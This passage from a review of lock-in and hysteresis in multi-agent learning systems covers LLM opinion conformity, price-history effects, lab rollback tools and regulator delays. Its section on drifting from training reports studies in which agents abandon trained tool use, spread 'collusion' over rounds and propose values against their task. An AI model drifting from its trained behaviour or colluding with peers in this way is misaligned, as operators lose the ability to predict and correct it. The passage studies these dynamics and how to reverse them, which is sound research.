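where β (beta) is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own leaning towards A. This is the choice rule of the technology users, with β equal to 1/(2T) and h equal to −0.2 in the worked example. The language models receive no reward for agreeing, but their tendency to follow the majority has the same effect as the technology payoffs.

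A group can therefore hold either opinion if β is above 1 and the leaning, h, is small enough. The limit on h is about 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. More than 60 per cent of opinion pairs met both conditions for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent did for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

De Marzo and colleagues added agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents, then removed them to see whether the group would return to its original opinion. On a question about gender, 35 fixed agents changed the group's opinion, and it stayed changed after they were removed. On a question about renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group went back to favouring renewables even when 225 fixed agents had been added.

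The formula also predicts how many agents would undo a lasting change. In a group of 50 with β = 2 and h = 0.1, which leans slightly towards A, about 15 agents fixed on B would push the group to B, where it would stay after they leave. About six agents fixed on A would then bring it back. De Marzo and colleagues describe such shifts as irreversible, but this is true only if nobody intervenes in the opposite direction.

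They also traced the whole loop by moving gradually from 30 agents fixed on one opinion to 30 fixed on the other, and back. Each stage allowed only 50 updates for settling and 25 for measurement. If each update involved one randomly chosen agent, as in the basic simulation, about 22 per cent of the group had no chance to respond before the next stage, and this delay may have widened the loop. The runs in which the fixed agents left are better evidence for two lasting regimes, as are further runs that started from the disfavoured opinion and mostly stayed there where the formula predicted they would.

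Agents that answer alone, without the list, give the opinion the model leans towards. Because the agents have no memory, an operator should also be able to return the group to its original opinion by asking every agent once in this way. For the same reason, a safety test of single agents would not reveal the state of the group. Changing the models' sampling temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 made no significant difference to the choice curve, so a pulse of exploration in that range would probably not help.

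### Predictions that depend on past prices

Agents can also respond to a history that should be irrelevant. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, gave 50 GPT-5 agents a choice of whether to take part in an activity that is worth more when more agents join. An agent's payoff is

θ + βN − p,

where θ (theta) is its private value for taking part, from 0 to 49, N is the number of participants and p is the price. Here β is the strength of the network effect. Each agent had to predict N.

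Economists solve such a game by assuming that everyone expects the same number of participants and is right. The solution is N = (50 − p)/(1 − β), as long as it lies between 0 and 50. If β = 0.75 and the price p is 42.5, 30 agents join. Apart from rounding, each price has only one solution, so earlier prices should not affect how many agents join.

The agents saw past rounds as text in their context. Liu and colleagues varied the order of prices and the number of rounds shown, and these changes made a difference. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) in the predicted number of participants.

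| Price history shown to the agents | Error at β = 0.25 | Error at β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Steady rise or fall, latest round only | 6.2 to 9.0 | 11.1 to 17.2 |
| Steady rise or fall, longest history | 2.2 to 2.5 | 5.0 to 5.2 |
| Swings that get smaller, longest history | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| Swings that get larger, longest history | 4.3 | 9.1 |

The last two rows come from the same six prices in opposite order, but the errors differ by about half. A long history of steady change helped the agents most. Without history, they predicted too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones.

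This shows that the order of events affects predictions, but the effect may be temporary. Each error is an average over six prices, and the agents had a different amount of history at each price. An experimenter could bring two groups to the same price, one from above and one from below, and then hold the price constant. If their predictions converged, the past would have caused only a delay. Deleting the history would remove its influence immediately, but at β = 0.75 the agents would again be wrong by 14 participants.

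### Agents that drift from their training

A record of rewards can also override behaviour that developers trained into a model's weights. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a programming tool for mathematics. They trained one version with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, and another with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem.

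The weights then stayed fixed while each agent solved up to five easy problems, with its past strategies and rewards in its context, before facing a hard one. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 from the reward, and reasoning without it subtracted 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem added 1.2, so an agent that could solve it unaided received a net reward of 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. A correct answer to a hard problem added 5, so using the tool increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

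| Model | Tool use on hard problems, no easy ones first | Tool use after five easy ones | Accuracy, no easy ones first | Accuracy after five easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Skipping the tool was sensible on easy problems, and the agents carried the habit over to hard ones. The versions with extra training lost the most accuracy. They ended slightly below the original model, but with only 157 hard problems, that gap could be due to chance.

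Han and colleagues did not test whether the agents would go back to using the tool. Each run ended with a single hard problem, so the agents could not learn from a series of hard problems that the tool was worth using again. The design implies that deleting the record would restore the tool use shown in the table's first column of results, since the weights had not changed, but the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned.

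The researchers then looked at how violations spread in groups of eight agents. Each agent decided whether to "collude", and training had taught some versions not to. If enough agents colluded, everyone's money grew by 20 per cent. If too few did, the colluders lost 20 per cent and the others kept what they had. There were three rounds, and before each new one, all agents saw everyone's previous choices and the results.

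When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8 per cent of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1 per cent after DPO and 35.7 per cent after GRPO. These rates match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 choices, a small sample equivalent to seven games of eight agents. Collusion then increased over the rounds. In one group of GRPO agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents to succeed, early attempts usually failed and collusion declined, often almost to zero.

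Early luck can therefore decide the outcome. If each GRPO agent colluded independently with a probability of 35.7 per cent, about three groups in ten would reach four colluders in the first round and see the strategy succeed, while the rest would see it fail.

"Collusion" may be a misleading name for this behaviour. In Han and colleagues' example prompt, it means investing in a shared pool, which no rule in the prompt forbids. A group that stopped investing would be worse off. Only four of the eight agents need to invest, so once all eight do, a single agent gets the same return whether it invests or not. Individual rewards therefore do not sustain the new behaviour, which probably persists because the agents imitate each other.

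Trained behaviour lasted better in a bargaining game where each agent had to push a number up or down. Over six rounds, more and more of the untrained Qwen agents and the GPT-4.1-mini agents proposed values that went against their task. Violations stayed low among DPO-trained agents, so a record of past results does not always override training.

### When people are part of the loop

Developers train language models on what people write, and people then read what the models produce. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. The loop changes both the models' weights and people's beliefs, so restoring an old model would not restore what its users used to believe.

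Their mathematical model has N members, one language model and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown number. The people make their own observations and also learn from the language model, which learns from them. The language model gives each person's belief a weight λ₁ (lambda), and each person gives the language model's belief a weight λ₂. Nobody allows for the fact that the answers they receive partly repeat their own earlier views. False beliefs take hold if

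(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With four people, N is 5 and the threshold is reached when both weights are 0.5. Suppose both are 0.6 and one person makes an observation. The language model gives it a weight of 0.6 and passes it on to four people, who each give it a weight of 0.36. When the model learns from all four, the observation's weight in the model becomes 4 × 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.86, which is 1.44 times what it was before. After five such rounds, its weight is about six times the original, although nobody has observed anything new.

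If both weights are 0.4, each trip multiplies the observation's influence by 0.64, so the echoes fade. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so they eventually outweigh fading echoes but not echoes that grow exponentially. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if and only if the threshold is not exceeded. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 exceed it, although the researchers note that people tend to trust large groups less.

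Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only while trust stays high. If trust falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after 20 trips, the echoes of an early observation take about 16 more trips to shrink back to their original weight, and then people's own observations take over. The switching and return thresholds are the same, so the model has a delay but no hysteresis. The equations assume that people keep making observations and never forget them, so real people might recover less easily.

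The researchers also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which summarised the group's own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The prompts specified how much the agents should trust the authority and never supplied new facts, so the simulation does not test whether the agreement would survive contrary evidence. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also warns that language-model agents behave inconsistently and with bias in social simulations, which makes them uncertain substitutes for people.

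Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations that users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They then checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a model version trained on newer data. The trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. A separate analysis compared heavy users with themselves over time. All six measures of variety indicated a loss after new versions arrived, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

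Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, since they cannot rule out other causes and do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at some tasks, which would change what people ask about without changing what they believe. The range of topics could also narrow without anyone holding a false belief.

The data include no period in which the loop was broken, so they cannot show whether variety would recover. The researchers propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such an experiment could test whether variety recovers by restoring the original answers for some participants and following what they write afterwards.

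## What holds each regime in place and what would reverse it

The table compares the cases by what keeps the new behaviour going after the old conditions return.

| Case | Condition varied | What carries the memory | Reversal test | Did the old behaviour return? | What reversed it, or would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers that farm | Growth of wild plants | The agents' networks | Yes | Not within the range tested | Unknown |
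| Two technologies | Temperature | The other learners' choices | Yes, in an equation | Not at any temperature | A bonus above 1.2 for the old technology |
| Shared resource | Discount factor | The partner's policy | Yes, in an equation | Yes, at about 0.71, after a switch at 0.83 | Lowering the discount factor |
| Vaccination | Cost of the vaccine | Probably outdated estimates | Yes, with no comparison of speeds | Yes, but late (no figures given) | Lower cost; more exploration shortens the lag |
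| Pricing algorithms | Rivals, or one forced price | Each seller's estimates, fitted to its rival | No | Not tested | New rivals, but only for a time |
| Networks that stop learning | Floor friction or early training | One network's weights or its exploration setting | No | Not tested | Resetting layers or exploration |
| Language models choosing a name | Number of committed agents | Every agent's record of recent rounds | In part | Not tested after the committed agents left | Agents committed to the old name |
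| Language models choosing an opinion | Number of agents with a fixed opinion | The list of current opinions | Yes | On some questions | Agents fixed on the old opinion |

The memory column relies partly on inference, because none of these studies ran the complete fresh-learner test. The inference is safe for the agents with opinions, which have fixed weights and no other record of the past. It is unclear whether each farmer's own network would keep it farming or it farms because the others do.

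Hamon and colleagues' simplified equations for the farmers do not resolve this. The researchers lowered the regrowth rate of wild plants, μ, from 1.2 to 0.8 and then raised it again. The population switched to farming as μ fell and was still farming when μ rose back past the value where the switch had happened. It returns to foraging only at a higher value of μ.

But these equations contain no learning, and farming persists in them for a different reason. Farmers remove wild plants 1.4 times as fast as foragers do, which makes the plants scarcer and foraging harder. Under farming, wild plants settle at a share μ/(μ + 1.4) of the land, compared with μ/(μ + 1) under foraging, so they would have to regrow 1.4 times as fast to be as common among farmers as they were among foragers. In the full simulation, trained farmers hardly eat wild plants, so the return threshold in the equations is a poor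 guide to when those farmers would go back to foraging.

### Matching the remedy to the memory

If the memory is in one network's weights, an operator can reset part of the network or load a version saved before the switch. The robot that had trained too much on its first experiences was such a case, since a new network learned well from the same data. A reset also discards useful skills, so it makes sense to try raising exploration first, which was enough for the robot arm with the locked joint.

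If the memory is in the other agents' policies, changing one agent is usually not enough. A technology user that switches alone does worse and soon switches back. Enough agents have to change together to move the group into the other basin of attraction. A temporary rise in exploration, a committed minority or a simultaneous reset can achieve this. The number needed varies widely, from one agent among 48 in one naming game to more than 40 per cent of the technology users.

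If the memory is in the environment, agents restored to their old policies may learn the new strategy again. In the model of 1,000 learners on a network, a fully depleted resource could not regrow even after the learners began to cooperate, so restoring their earlier policies would not have helped. Restoring only the resource can also fail if the learners' policies still favor depleting it. The operator then has to restore both the resource and the policies, or stop the agents from acting while the environment recovers. There is little evidence on this because most of the simulations reset the environment or let it recover by itself.

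If the memory is in data or context, the operator has to clear that as well. A reset network that trains on an old replay buffer may relearn what the reset removed. In the naming game, the operator has to clear every agent's record at once.

A regime can be held in place in more than one of these locations at once. For example, people who have learned a false belief from a language model will keep writing it down after the developer restores an older model, and the next model may learn it from their writing. An operator who doesn't know which locations are involved can try each remedy on a copy of the system before changing the original.

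### Rolling back agents that are already in use

Engineers have begun to build tools that return language-model agents to an earlier point after an error. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its environment together and keeps notes from the failed attempt so the agent does not repeat it.

Keeping notes through a rollback is risky because, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out, restoring the environment can make statements about it false. For example, a note that a file no longer exists is wrong after the rollback restores it. Conversely, correcting an agent's information does not undo the agent's changes to its environment.

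Rollback cannot undo every effect. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes internal states, which a system can reconstruct, from external effects, which need compensation. For instance, an agent that has paid a supplier needs a refund.

Restoring a saved copy can make matters worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a restored agent may repeat an action because the copy was saved before the action took place. If the agent words its request slightly differently the second time, the server may treat it as a new one. The paper also describes two protective systems. Cordon holds outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked them. Planarian records a compensating action for every remote change and carries these out during a rollback, which works only if a suitable compensation exists and succeeds.

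The paper also warns that a rewound agent can conflict with its peers, because they expect the newer behaviour. This is a practical case of the problem facing a lone technology user. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that systems can increasingly detect when stored information has become wrong, but can much less often undo the consequences.

These tools repair errors within a task. The most detailed advice for whole groups of agents is in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It describes how agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops too fast for people to stop. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A temporary halt in trading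 gave people time to react.

For safety-critical systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require:

- pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when behaviour passes set limits
- limits on the size and frequency of learning updates
- control over whether agents update at the same time
- limits on how many agents interact.

These measures are meant mainly to counter instability, and some could make lock-in worse. A pause interrupts a feedback loop, but pricing algorithms that resume with the same estimates will charge the same prices. Smaller learning updates make a sudden switch to a new regime less likely, but they also slow the return to the old one. If an operator restores agents to an earlier version in small batches, each batch may relearn the current regime from the other agents before the next batch is restored.

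Restoring the agents' earlier strategies is the most direct remedy, but it requires copies of all the agents, their data and their environment saved at the same moment. Hammond and colleagues note that the usual documentation for AI models describes a single system that stays fixed after training. For systems that keep learning, they recommend a newer kind of documentation called "reward reports". They acknowledge that research on these dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games with simple learners, so nobody yet knows how well the measures would work on advanced agents.

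### Warning signs before a switch

Reversal would matter less if operators could detect an approaching switch. One possible sign is the slowing near a threshold seen in the shared-resource game. When learners recover more slowly from a disturbance, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation), and random disturbances add up to larger swings (higher variance). Barfuss and colleagues suggest using these signs to detect nearby transitions in groups of learners, but they do not test the idea.

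The technology example shows how much notice an operator might get. Its learning rule implies that a small disturbance to the learners' estimates fades at a rate of

δ(1 − 2x(1 − x)/T)

per round, where δ is the learning rate, x the share on the wasteful technology, W, and T the temperature. With δ = 0.1, recovery takes the following times.

| Temperature | Share on W | Rounds until half the disturbance has faded |
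|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.97% | 7 |
| 0.20 | 98% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 13 |
| 0.28 | 88% | 26 |
| 0.29 | 83% | about 180 |

The W regime disappears at a temperature just above 0.29. If an operator raised the temperature in steps of 0.05, recovery would take 13 rounds at 0.25, about twice as long as at the starting temperature, and the regime would disappear at the next step, 0.30.

Variance is a less reliable warning sign here. In a group of fixed size, the chance variance in the share on W is proportional to x(1 − x). As the temperature rises from 0.1 to 0.2, this variance grows about 65-fold because more learners are exploring, but recovery takes only about 30 per cent longer. An alarm based on variance would therefore go off long before the regime was in danger.

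*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), which looked for these signs in students' scores on mathematics exercises, reports that noisier surroundings can cause false alarms in the same way. Among students whose signals came long before they dropped out, nearly 78 per cent later moved to a very different level of performance, so most of these apparent false alarms preceded real changes.

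The study also stresses that slower recovery shows that stability is weakening, but not which direction the change will take. For example, the technology users' learning follows the same equation as the stag hunters', so identical warnings would come before a switch that raises the technology users' payoff and one that halves the hunters'.

Warning signals can also fail to appear. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many variables, the stable ones can hide the growing variance and autocorrelation of the one that is about to change. The lack of a signal in an average over many agents therefore doesn't rule out a coming change. A small group of technology users can also leave W by chance, with no earlier change in conditions to detect.

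A result from outside machine learning gives further reason for caution. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slower recovery of hive temperature was not a usable warning that a honey bee colony would collapse.

Unlike beekeepers, experimenters with simulated learners can disturb a copy of the system and time its recovery directly. The forced price cut in the pricing experiments was a test of this kind. Repeating such a disturbance at each step of a reversal test would show whether recovery slows before the switch and, if so, how early.

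### A regulator that reacts too late

Even a correct warning takes time to act on. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a regulator that responds to what agents did some time ago. Agents can conform or behave "radically", which pays more but risks punishment. If x is the share of radical agents, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − Δ))],

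where a is the extra payoff from radical behaviour, C is the cost of punishment and Δ is the regulator's delay. The probability of punishment, p, rises with the share of radical agents that the regulator saw at the earlier time.

Without a delay, the share settles at a level x* where the expected punishment cancels the extra payoff. With a long delay, the regulator is still lenient while radical behaviour spreads, and still harsh after it has declined, so the share swings up and down. The swings begin when the delay exceeds

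Δc = π / [2ka x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)],

where k is the sharpness of the regulator's response. With Itkin's values (a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and x* of about 0.63), the critical delay is 0.47 time units. Doubling the sharpness reduces it to about 0.25, so a regulator that reacts more abruptly has to react sooner.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network, with 50 runs for each setting. Some agents ignored the regulator, some followed a simple rule based on its latest alarm level, and others used Q-learning. Itkin calls it "runaway" when radical behaviour exceeds 40 per cent of the group at some point in the second half of a run. The table shows how often this happened.

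| Delay in steps | Agents that ignore the regulator | Agents that follow the rule | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Itkin concludes that learning partly protects the group, because Q-learners remember past punishment and do not exploit every lenient period. This is plausible, but the experiment does not vary memory alone. Even without any delay, only about 42 per cent of the Q-learners' runs were stable, compared with all of the rule-following agents' runs.

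The word "runaway" also overstates the results. Even in those runs, the average share of radical agents in the second half never exceeded 30 per cent. Raising the limit from 40 to 50 per cent lowers the figure for rule-following agents at a delay of 20 from 96 to 64 per cent.

When the regulator also learned but received the same outdated information, runaway among Q-learners fell from 32 to 20 per cent of runs. With 50 runs per setting, this difference could be due to chance.

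The swings are not lock-in. In Itkin's equation, they grow smoothly from zero once the delay passes the critical value. If the delay is only slightly above that value, shortening it should stop the swings at the same delay where they began. Itkin did not shorten the delay during a simulation, so it is unknown whether Q-learners would also stop swinging there.

The study suggests that a strong correction meant to reverse a regime may arrive after the agents have already changed. Itkin recommends gradual responses and shorter delays. But a gradual response may never push a locked-in group past its threshold, as the technology users show. One way to resolve this conflict is to work out the necessary push on a copy of the system, then apply it at full strength until the group settles, without readjusting it in response to old measurements.

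### When lock-in is worth keeping

Some persistent regimes need no remedy. In the shared-resource game, a temporary rise in the discount factor can lead two defecting agents to cooperate, and both keep benefiting after the factor returns to 0.75.

Barfuss and colleagues describe hysteresis as a form of collective memory that designers could use. They suggest that groups might learn cooperative skills under one set of training environments and keep those skills as the environments change.

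Remedies for unwanted lock-in can also erase this kind of memory. With the discount factor unchanged, a large increase in exploration or a reset of both agents can bring defection back. Replacing one agent at a time is safer, because a newcomer can learn to cooperate from an experienced partner that nearly always cooperates.
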